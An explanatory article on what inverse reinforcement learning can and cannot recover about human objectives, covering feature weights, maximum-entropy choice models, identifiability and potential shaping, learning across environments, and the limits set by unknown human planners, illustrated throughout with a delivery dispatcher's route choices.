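# What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot recover about human objectives

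## How inverse reinforcement learning works and what is claimed about its limits

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL works in reverse, searching for a reward function that would account for observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a way of modelling another agent's preferences without having to specify them by hand. Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer what shoppers value from what they buy. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences typically looks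 at single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences of decisions, in which a step may make sense only because of what it makes possible later.

Engineers first wanted IRL for practical reasons, such as teaching a machine to drive. Some AI researchers have since proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values. How well this would work depends on how much a person's behaviour can reveal about their objective, and on what a capable machine would do with an incomplete objective.

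Suppose a dispatcher chooses night routes for delivery vans and cares about the minutes a trip takes, the tolls, and the noise it brings to residents along the way. The company's logs record only the minutes and the tolls. A computer system (the learner) studies these logs to infer what the dispatcher (the demonstrator) wants. Each thing the dispatcher cares about is a component of the objective. A number in the learner's data that stands for a component is a feature, and a component's weight is how much one unit of it adds to or takes from the reward. Suppose also that the dispatcher would accept two extra minutes to save one euro of toll, and half a minute to spare one home the noise. Three routes might then compare as follows, with tolls and noise converted to minutes.

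| Route | Minutes | Tolls (€) | Homes disturbed | Full cost to the dispatcher | Cost on minutes and tolls alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 6 | 10 | 47 | 42 |
| Ring road | 40 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Back streets | 34 | 0 | 80 | 74 | 34 |

The dispatcher likes the motorway best and the back streets least. Ranking the routes by minutes and tolls alone reverses that order, even though the weights on both are correct.

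### The inverse problem

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (for a van, perhaps its junction and the time of night), a set of actions (which road to take next), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each new state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there. The process also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

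A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or how likely each action is. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it collects on average, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. Reinforcement learning looks for an optimal policy given the whole process, including the reward.

Russell (1998) posed the reverse of the reinforcement learning problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) treated it mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner knows everything about the process except the reward. It observes optimal behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a finite set of recorded paths, and has to find the reward function that the behaviour optimises.

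For a finite set of states they worked out exactly which reward functions fit. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives a readable account of the result. Label the demonstrator's action in every state a₁. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one for each state. The value V of the demonstrator's policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads on average to better states, which is to say:

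(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

A great many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and address it with tie-breaking rules. The rules favor reward functions whose rewards are small and mostly zero, and under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researcher and are not evidence about the demonstrator. Later theorems establish which further assumptions would leave only one reward function.

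### Weights on features

A separate reward for every state is unworkable when there are millions of states, so most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φ(s) lists the k features of state s and w lists their weights. The designer chooses the features in advance, and the learner finds w. This suits the many cases in which people know what they care about but cannot say how much of one thing they would trade for another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. They could drive well but did not believe they could confidently write down the weights.

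For the dispatcher, φ has two entries, minutes and tolls, so no pair of weights the learner tries can represent a preference about noise.

The linear form has a convenient consequence, which Abbeel and Ng built their method on. Define the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π].

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations differ by a distance of at most ε, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, the policies' values differ by at most ε. So a learner can do as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, without discovering w. It can estimate those expectations by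 averaging over recorded paths.

The algorithm does this in rounds, starting with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε. At that point, some mixture of the policies found performs within ε of the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward.

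Abbeel and Ng tested inverse reinforcement learning in a driving simulator with five styles of driving, each demonstrated for two minutes. One style avoided collisions and another tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced each style, at least qualitatively. The weights mostly made sense, with negative weights on collisions and driving off the road for the careful driver. For a third style, which kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the learned weight on collisions was 0.0094, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane. Still, Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees only performance and nothing about the weights.

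They also considered rewards that the features cannot fully express. If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a leftover term, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the leftover's largest magnitude in any state. This bound is reassuring when the leftover is small, but much less so for the dispatcher, since a fleet could match the logged averages for minutes and tolls exactly and still wake far more people.

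### Better options, exponentially more often

Demonstrators are not perfectly consistent, and a driver who takes the slower road one night in five is not optimal under any sensible reward. IRL therefore needs a choice model, an assumed link between what the demonstrator wants and what they do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the best-known one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They noted that matching feature expectations leaves a further ambiguity, because many different patterns of behaviour produce the same average feature values. They chose the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's averages. This distribution adds no preference between paths beyond what the match requires.

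When each action has only one possible outcome, that distribution makes the probability of a path proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If one unit of reward corresponds to ten of the dispatcher's minutes, the model predicts from the full costs in the table that the dispatcher will take the motorway on 55 per cent of nights, the ring road on 41 per cent and the back streets on 4 per cent.

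The learner fits the model by adjusting the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. At each step, it adjusts the weights by the demonstrator's feature counts minus the counts predicted under the current weights. If the dispatcher pays more in tolls than the model predicts, the learner reduces the model's penalty on tolls, and it stops when the predicted and observed counts match. The result is a single set of path probabilities, but its meaning depends on the assumption that departures from the best route follow this exponential pattern. If the dispatcher systematically misjudges traffic, the learner may fit the mistake as a preference.

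Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The set-up is close to the dispatcher's. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors, but their data described roads using 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and did not measure stress. The improvement is good evidence that weights on such features help to predict routes, but it cannot show whether a dislike of some type of road is really a dislike of stress, danger or something else associated with it.

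### Describing, imitating and optimising

How much a missing component matters depends on how the result will be used. One use is to describe a person. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention cases in which knowing the rewards is a goal in itself, and Ng and Russell had in mind studying natural systems, such as animals. An account of the dispatcher that leaves out noise is incomplete, but a reader who knows about the omission can allow for it.

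Inverse reinforcement learning is also used for imitation, or apprenticeship learning. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) contrasts early work that tried to characterise the possible reward functions with later work that mostly sought a policy close to the demonstrated behaviour. An imitator can serve an objective that it doesn't represent. For example, a van that copies the dispatcher's routes street by street will avoid the back streets and let residents sleep, even though its data contains nothing about noise. Matching only the routes' average minutes and tolls would protect residents less.

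The third use is to give the inferred reward function to an optimiser as its objective. Ng and Russell thought of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is the appeal here, because weights on minutes and tolls apply in any city, unlike a policy, which is useful only in the city it was made for. But an optimiser that works from the weights no longer stays close to the dispatcher's habits, so it also loses any protection those habits provided.

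The proposal to use IRL to learn human values, which belongs under this third heading, grew out of a worry about writing objectives by hand. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that AI has mostly worked by giving machines fixed objectives, and that outside the laboratory we have very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly. If people act on objectives they cannot state, learning those objectives from behaviour is an obvious thing to try.

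In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell (2016), pointed out two flaws in the simplest version of IRL. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. This is easily fixed by making the robot's goal to maximize the human's reward. Second, IRL assumes that the demonstrator simply performs the task, but a person who wanted to be understood would often do better to explain, or to show the robot where the spare coffee is. The paper instead treats the human and the robot as partners in a game in which only the human knows the reward and both receive it. Neither change by itself supplies a missing component of the reward. A robot trying to maximize the dispatcher's reward, as it understands that reward, still won't account for noise unless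 the dispatcher conveys that it matters and the robot can represent it.

### The argument

The case against using a learned objective in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. IRL can weight only what the data measure.
2. Some of what people care about is not measured.
3. A strong optimiser sacrifices what its objective omits.
4. So an objective learned by IRL should not be handed to a strong optimiser without further safeguards.

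A strong optimiser is a system that can find and bring about options far outside those the demonstrator chose among. A route planner that picks from the three routes in the table doesn't qualify, but a system that could redesign the whole delivery network and send every van in the city down the same quiet street at 3 a.m. would come closer.

Abbeel and Ng note that a learner with a separate feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward function, which suggests an objection to the first premise. If the logs recorded which streets each van used, the learner could give each street its own weight, and it would penalize the back streets even though nobody had measured noise. So whether the premise holds depends on what "measure" covers. The street weights would capture the dispatcher's consideration for residents in this city, with its present homes, but they would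 not carry over to a new city because they would not represent why those streets were bad.

The taxi study illustrates the second premise, and Abbeel and Ng give a broader example in a footnote. They suggest that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to name in English but very hard to express as a function of the states in a model. How common and how large such gaps are is partly an empirical question.

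Most of the alarm comes from the third premise. *Of Myths and Moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Russell wrote that such a system will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Whether this happens depends on how the variables are related. In the table, the fast, free route is also the noisy one, so minimising minutes and tolls means waking people up. If the quickest roads had run through empty fields, the same optimiser would have kept the city quiet even though its objective ignored noise. Researchers use theorems on incomplete objectives to try to establish when the components conflict in this way and how much worse the conflict makes the outcome.

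The conclusion does not challenge the use of IRL to describe behaviour, or much of its use for imitation. Its final clause also allows that a learned objective might be safe to use if something else made up for the gaps. The conclusion does not follow if any one of the premises fails in a particular case, for instance because the data cover everything that matters, or because the optimiser can choose only among options that the demonstrator would have found acceptable.

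## What can be recovered when every component is measured

When the data measure every component of an objective, a learner with the right choice model can often recover the weights exactly. For example, suppose a second dispatcher, whose vans cross empty farmland at night, cares only about minutes and tolls, and the logs record both.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave only one possible value for it. An identifiable weight may still be hard to estimate, but the learner's error on it shrinks as the logs grow. If a weight is not identifiable, at least two values of it predict the same behaviour, so more logs of the same kind will never separate them.

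### Inequalities and equations

Suppose the dispatcher repeatedly faces two choices between a toll road and a free one. In both, the toll road costs 2 euros more. It saves 4 minutes in the first choice and 2 minutes in the second. Let a be the value of saving a minute and b the value of saving a euro. Taking the toll road then gains 4a − 2b in the first choice and 2a − 2b in the second.

A perfectly optimal dispatcher might always pay in the first case and never in the second. Then 4a − 2b ≥ 0 and 2a − 2b ≤ 0, so a euro is worth between one and two minutes. These are a small instance of the inequalities that Ng and Russell derived, and a = b = 0 satisfies them both. Further offers, such as 3 minutes for 2 euros, would narrow the range, but none would rule out a = b = 0. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the zero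 solution remains possible however many environments the learner observes. They therefore count a learner as successful if it gets the reward right for every demonstrator who has some preference.

A noisy dispatcher gives more away. Suppose this one pays the toll on 73 per cent of nights in the first choice and on 27 per cent in the second. Under the exponential choice model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal the difference in reward. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1 and that of 27/73 about −1, so:

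4a − 2b = 1

2a − 2b = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2a = 2, so a = 1 and b = 1.5, which means a euro is worth a minute and a half. Zero weights no longer fit, because they would have produced an even split.

Inconsistency helps because how often the noisy dispatcher chooses each option depends on how much better one is than the other, and a correct choice model can convert those frequencies into strengths of preference. A perfect demonstrator always chooses the better option, so the logs show which option is better but not by how much.

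Economists derived these equations from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the optimal policy in a Markov decision process almost always picks a single action in each state, whereas real records show different actions in the same state. Economists usually explain this variation by assuming that people choose optimally but respond to things the observer cannot see. In the standard version, each option's value includes a random shock from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the maximum-entropy model used in IRL give the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish a person with hidden reasons from one who randomises.

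The calculation also relied on a convention about units. Let τ be the level of noise, so that an option's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward divided by τ. The logs then determine only that a/τ = 1 and b/τ = 1.5. A dispatcher with weights of 2 and 3 who chooses twice as noisily would leave identical logs. The logs therefore determine the ratio of 1.5 minutes per euro, which is the same in both cases, but not the size of the weights. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice in both fields and sets τ to 1, which makes the noise level the unit of reward.

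Losing the scale doesn't affect an optimiser that serves one person, because doubling every weight doesn't change the best option. It would affect an optimiser that added up several people's objectives, because larger weights might mean that someone cares more or only that they choose more consistently. Recommending a route to one traveller requires only the ratios between weights. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

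The ratio of two weights can also be easier to estimate than the weights themselves. After 100 nights of each toll-road choice, the standard errors would be about 0.16 on a and 0.25 on b, but only 0.08 on b/a, because the errors in a and b tend to have the same sign and partly cancel in the ratio.

### Choices with later consequences

So far each choice has been over as soon as the dispatcher made it. In a longer sequence, a road may be worth taking for where it leads. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows:

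Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is its value to a demonstrator who keeps choosing in the same noisy way. With τ = 1, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q values, so the learner can calculate differences in Q. These differences don't determine r, because many different reward functions produce the same ones.

To construct one, take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

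r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Suppose that the new value of every state is V(s) − Φ(s). Substituting this into the definition of Q gives:

Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action in state s loses the same amount of value, Φ(s). The value of the state therefore falls by Φ(s), as supposed, and the differences between actions stay the same. Behaviour doesn't change either, whether the demonstrator is noisy or perfectly optimal. Researchers call this kind of change to the reward potential shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the converse holds for noisy demonstrators, so two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by potential shaping.

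For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 5 at a riverside junction and 0 everywhere else. Driving to the junction now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Driving away one step later subtracts 5, which discounts to 4.5, so the two changes cancel. The logs therefore cannot show whether the dispatcher likes reaching the river and hates leaving it, or is indifferent to it.

Φ can take any value in any state, so observing one demonstrator leaves as many free numbers in the reward as there are states. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) starts from this result. One reward that fits is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. An agent with that reward would never need to plan ahead, because the reward is already highest for the actions the demonstrator takes most often. Van der Laan and colleagues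 show that this reward still correctly measures how much better one policy is than another in the same environment, including policies the demonstrator never used, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state.

This ambiguity causes errors when the environment changes, because the term E[Φ(s′)] was calculated from the old transition probabilities. Suppose roadworks divert the road that used to lead to the river. A shaped learned reward still includes a bonus of 4.5 for taking that road, but the van no longer reaches the junction where the bonus would cancel. An optimiser would send vans that way with no real benefit. These errors arise in new settings, where a learned reward should be most useful.

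### Assumptions that settle the reward

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action, a₀, in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option (for a shopper, perhaps buying nothing), whose reward an analyst might reasonably set to zero. A shaping change must then leave the reward of a₀ unchanged, which requires Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] in every state s, where s′ is the state that follows a₀. The largest absolute value of Φ is therefore at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, Φ must be zero everywhere, and only one reward function remains.

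The method returns a single answer even if the assumption is wrong. For a dispatcher, the reward for keeping a van at the depot might be zero on weekdays and well below zero on Sundays. If an analyst sets both to zero, the method shifts the Sunday difference into the rewards of other actions. Its predictions would still be right for the same roads but might be wrong for new ones.

It also helps to assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. Shaping then has to add the same amount for every action in a state, so all of them must lead to the same average Φ. If the actions lead to sufficiently different places, only a constant Φ achieves this, and the learner can identify the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues show that this requires a matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities to have a rank, or number of independent rows,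 exactly one less than the number of states.

This condition fails whenever the state includes something the demonstrator cannot influence. If the state includes the weather, Φ can assign any value to rain, because no choice of road makes rain more or less likely. The logs may show how rain changes the dispatcher's routes, but not how strongly the dispatcher prefers a dry night to a rainy one.

Linear features restrict the reward in another way. A learner with two features adjusts only two weights, and a combination of minutes and tolls would have the form of a shaping change only by coincidence. But some features do have that form, such as the net height gained on each road. Every route from the depot to a given customer gains the same net height, so the feature's weight doesn't affect the choice of route and the learner cannot recover it, even if the logs record the height perfectly. Total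 climb, ignoring descents, differs between routes, so the dispatcher's choices could reveal its weight.

In all these cases the learner also needs the discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

### Finding the weights and the gaps between them

A learner does not usually solve equations one choice at a time. It adjusts the weights step by step, as in the taxi study. With the noise level at 1, each step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus those that the model predicts under weights w:

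∇L(w) = μ(demonstrator) − μ(w)

In the toll example, a learner that starts from zero weights predicts an even split. Over one night of each choice, the predicted averages are 3 minutes saved and 2 euros spent. The dispatcher actually saves 3.46 minutes on average and spends the same 2 euros. The first step therefore raises the value of a minute and leaves the value of a euro unchanged. The model then predicts too many toll trips, so later steps also raise the value of a euro. The search ends at a = 1 and b = 1.5, where the predicted averages match the actual ones.

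*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that this gradient matches that of the likelihood of a finite record only if every action has one certain outcome. When roads jam at random, the likelihood contains an extra term for how lucky the recorded trips were. The term averages out with unlimited data, but in a finite record it can give the likelihood several peaks, and a search may stop at the wrong one. Following the difference in features avoids this because it minimises a convex function, which has no false minima.

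The curvature of that function also shows which weights the learner can never find. The function's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move in each direction. The directions with zero curvature make up the Hessian's kernel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel. The kernel includes combinations of features that amount to potential shaping, and combinations that affect the reward only in situations no policy can reach.

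Suppose every toll road costs 1 euro for each 2 minutes it saves. Whether to pay 2 euros to save 4 minutes depends on 4a − 2b. Whether to pay 1 euro to save 2 minutes depends on 2a − b, which is half of that, so the second choice adds no information. Raising a by 1 and b by 2 changes neither expression, so the kernel is the direction (1, 2). Choices on those roads will never let the learner separate the value of a minute from the value of a euro, even though the logs record both minutes and euros.

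Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the kernel is the same whatever the true weights are. A learner that has the features and the transition probabilities can therefore find the kernel before it has any demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating an agent that acts at random. The check covers only combinations of the learner's features, so it misses any component without a feature, such as noise in the first dispatcher's logs.

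Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in the identifiable directions, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trips, so ten times as many trips cut the typical error to about a third. When each action has only one possible outcome and the choice model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

### Learning from more than one environment

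If the toll operator halved its prices for a month, saving 4 minutes would cost 1 euro and the choice would depend on 4a − b. Records from that month, together with the older ones, would be enough to determine both weights. A change of environment helps because two reward functions that lead to the same choices on one set of roads will often lead to different choices on another.

Amin and Singh worked out how much can be recovered when demonstrators are perfectly optimal and rewards depend only on the state. They separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is that different numbers can represent the same preferences. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the unit doesn't alter behaviour in any environment. The second is that the environments observed so far may not distinguish two different sets of preferences.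 Observing behaviour in new environments can remove this second ambiguity.

Their method assumes at first that the learner can set the transition probabilities freely. It begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The learner pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay put or move to the partner state. The choice shows which of the two is better. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying and a lottery over the best and worst states. The learner adjusts the lottery's odds until it finds those at which the demonstrator would switch.

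The number of environments this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 1,000 states and an error of at most 0.01 on a scale from worst to best, about 27 would be enough. So a learner that can keep changing the choices the demonstrator faces can converge on one answer, even using only the inequalities from a perfect demonstrator.

Amin and Singh accept that such complete control is unrealistic. They also tested a learner that could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error on any square was above 5 even under the best settings they tried. After 25 random mazes, it was 0.97. When the learner instead chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to 0.27.

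With noisy demonstrators, two environments can be enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities. A change to the reward leaves both demonstrators' behaviour the same only if it is a shaping change in both environments. This leads to another rank test, which anyone who knows the transition probabilities can run in advance. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. The condition held in all 100 of their trials with random environments of 18 states. It also held on a grid of 100 squares where the environments differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring square, 20 per cent of the time in one and 40 per cent in the other. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also suffice if one is more patient than the other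 and the learner knows both discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of everything else. Their example models a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, so the test required a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. The rank met the enlarged test's requirement of 803, and they recovered the three weights exactly.

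Failing to identify the reward did not always matter. Even without the three features, any reward that fitted the first two environments also gave optimal behaviour in a third with much larger swings in productivity. The unidentified part concerned things that the firm could not affect in any of the three environments. This argument would no longer apply if the system using the reward had more influence than the demonstrator. One dispatcher's vans hardly alter a city's traffic, so we may not be able to infer from the logs what quiet roads are worth apart from the minutes they save. A system that controlled every van in the city could change the traffic, and it would be relying on a value for quiet roads that no one had estimated.

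Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so the choice of environments also matters. Villin and colleagues (November 2026) let the learner choose from a fixed list. It first goes through each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights, then picks the environment whose Hessian has the most curvature in the directions where the estimate is least certain. If the features and noise level are known and the reward is linear, they guarantee that the shortfall from using the learned reward in any listed environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list.

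In tests on 100 random mazes of 49 squares each, a version of the method that skipped the opening round of turns needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that rotated through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. In such a maze the demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

Most of the benefit seems to come from variety, with careful selection mattering more when some environments are redundant. In another experiment, Villin and colleagues trained learners on 100 demonstrations and measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the shortfall was 0.029 with active choice, 0.032 with rotation and 0.182 with a single environment. When they differed unevenly, the figures were 0.126,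 0.196 and 0.244. The demonstrators in all these experiments were programs that followed the assumed choice model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that human choices would be as informative.

For an environment that is not on the list, the shortfall can include a further term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term comes from directions in the reward that none of the listed environments reveal, so only adding different environments can shrink it. For instance, logs from any number of inland cities would not show how a dispatcher weighs the price of a ferry against a long drive around the bay.

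## Why the recovered weights depend on a model of human choice

The learner recovered weights of 1 for each minute saved and 1.5 for each euro from the second dispatcher's logs by assuming that the dispatcher takes every toll fully into account. Suppose the operator collects half of each toll at the barrier and bills the rest at the end of the month, and the dispatcher considers only the half collected at the barrier when choosing a road. If this dispatcher gives a euro a weight of 3, a 2-euro toll counts as 3 × 1 = 3. A dispatcher who gives a euro a weight of 1.5 and considers the whole toll would also count it as 1.5 × 2 = 3. Both pay on 73 per cent of nights in the first choice and on 27 per cent in the second, so their logs are identical.

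The logs determine only the product of the weight and the share of the toll that the dispatcher notices. More nights of data won't separate the two, and neither will a change in prices, because halving a toll also halves the part that the dispatcher notices. Yet the two dispatchers want different things. Paying 2 euros to save 4 minutes is a net gain of 1 minute if a euro is worth a minute and a half, and a net loss of 2 minutes if it is worth three. A route planner that counted tolls in full and used the weight of 1.5 would take that road every night, even for the dispatcher whose true weight is three, who now makes that mistake often but not always.

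Occasional forgetfulness can cause much the same error. If a dispatcher with the weight of 3 notices the whole toll on half of the nights and none of it on the others, the figures become 55 and 45 per cent. The exponential choice model fits them with weights of about 0.2 per minute and 0.3 per euro, which again makes a euro worth a minute and a half and makes the dispatcher look merely erratic. A wider range of offers would expose this error, since a forgetful dispatcher will often pay 20 euros to save 2 minutes. But the learner can use that evidence only if its model of choice allows for forgetfulness.

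The company could also run a test by showing the full toll on a screen. A dispatcher with a weight of 3 would then pay in the first choice on only 12 per cent of nights. The learner would still have to assume that the screen changed what the dispatcher noticed but not what the dispatcher cared about.

### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. They assume the learner knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would not help. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

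The first result follows directly, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Every such pair is compatible with the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the learner adopts, some reward function makes that policy's shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

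A learner that assumes nothing about planners was bound to fail. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations, and the main part of the paper explains why this also fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. They compare the true account of a person with three degenerate ones, shown here for the dispatcher.

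| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the dispatcher does, 0 for anything else | Fully rational, and wants exactly the routes already taken |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the dispatcher does, 0 for anything else | Fully anti-rational, and dislikes every route taken |
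| Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Indifferent to everything |

None of the pairs in the table can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Running that simplest pair's planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for π need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. A few more instructions then turn π into any of the pairs in the table.

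The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the resulting choices, but the true pair also has to specify how far each choice fell short of what the person wanted. Their claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, based on evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and that people sometimes reverse their own when they hear a counter-argument.

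The proved part also has a gap, because complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. But another result in the paper needs no conjecture about human biases. If both halves of the true pair are reversed, so that the planner treats every reward as its negative and the reward function changes sign, the reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. In any reasonable language, the reversed pair's program is barely longer. So even if the learner found the correct account of the dispatcher, it would have almost no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer that account to one in which the dispatcher loves paying tolls, hates saving time and reliably picks the wrong road.

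### What ordinary assumptions can add

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a few into the learner.

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the strangest candidates. If people get what they want more often than chance, the anti-rational account is wrong. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it.

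The theorem's extreme cases therefore pose little practical threat. Choosing among planners that all seem human is harder. Overlooking half of a toll is as ordinary as noticing all of it, and the learner can't determine from a general belief in human competence which of the two a particular dispatcher does.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet, wanting either to win the money or to lose it to an opponent she hopes to charm. In the first case she calls because her cards are strong, and in the second because her opponent's confidence suggests that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Anyone who could read her decision procedure would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from the opponent's manner. However, they would first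 need to know which quantity in her brain represented her chances, since those quantities are not labeled.

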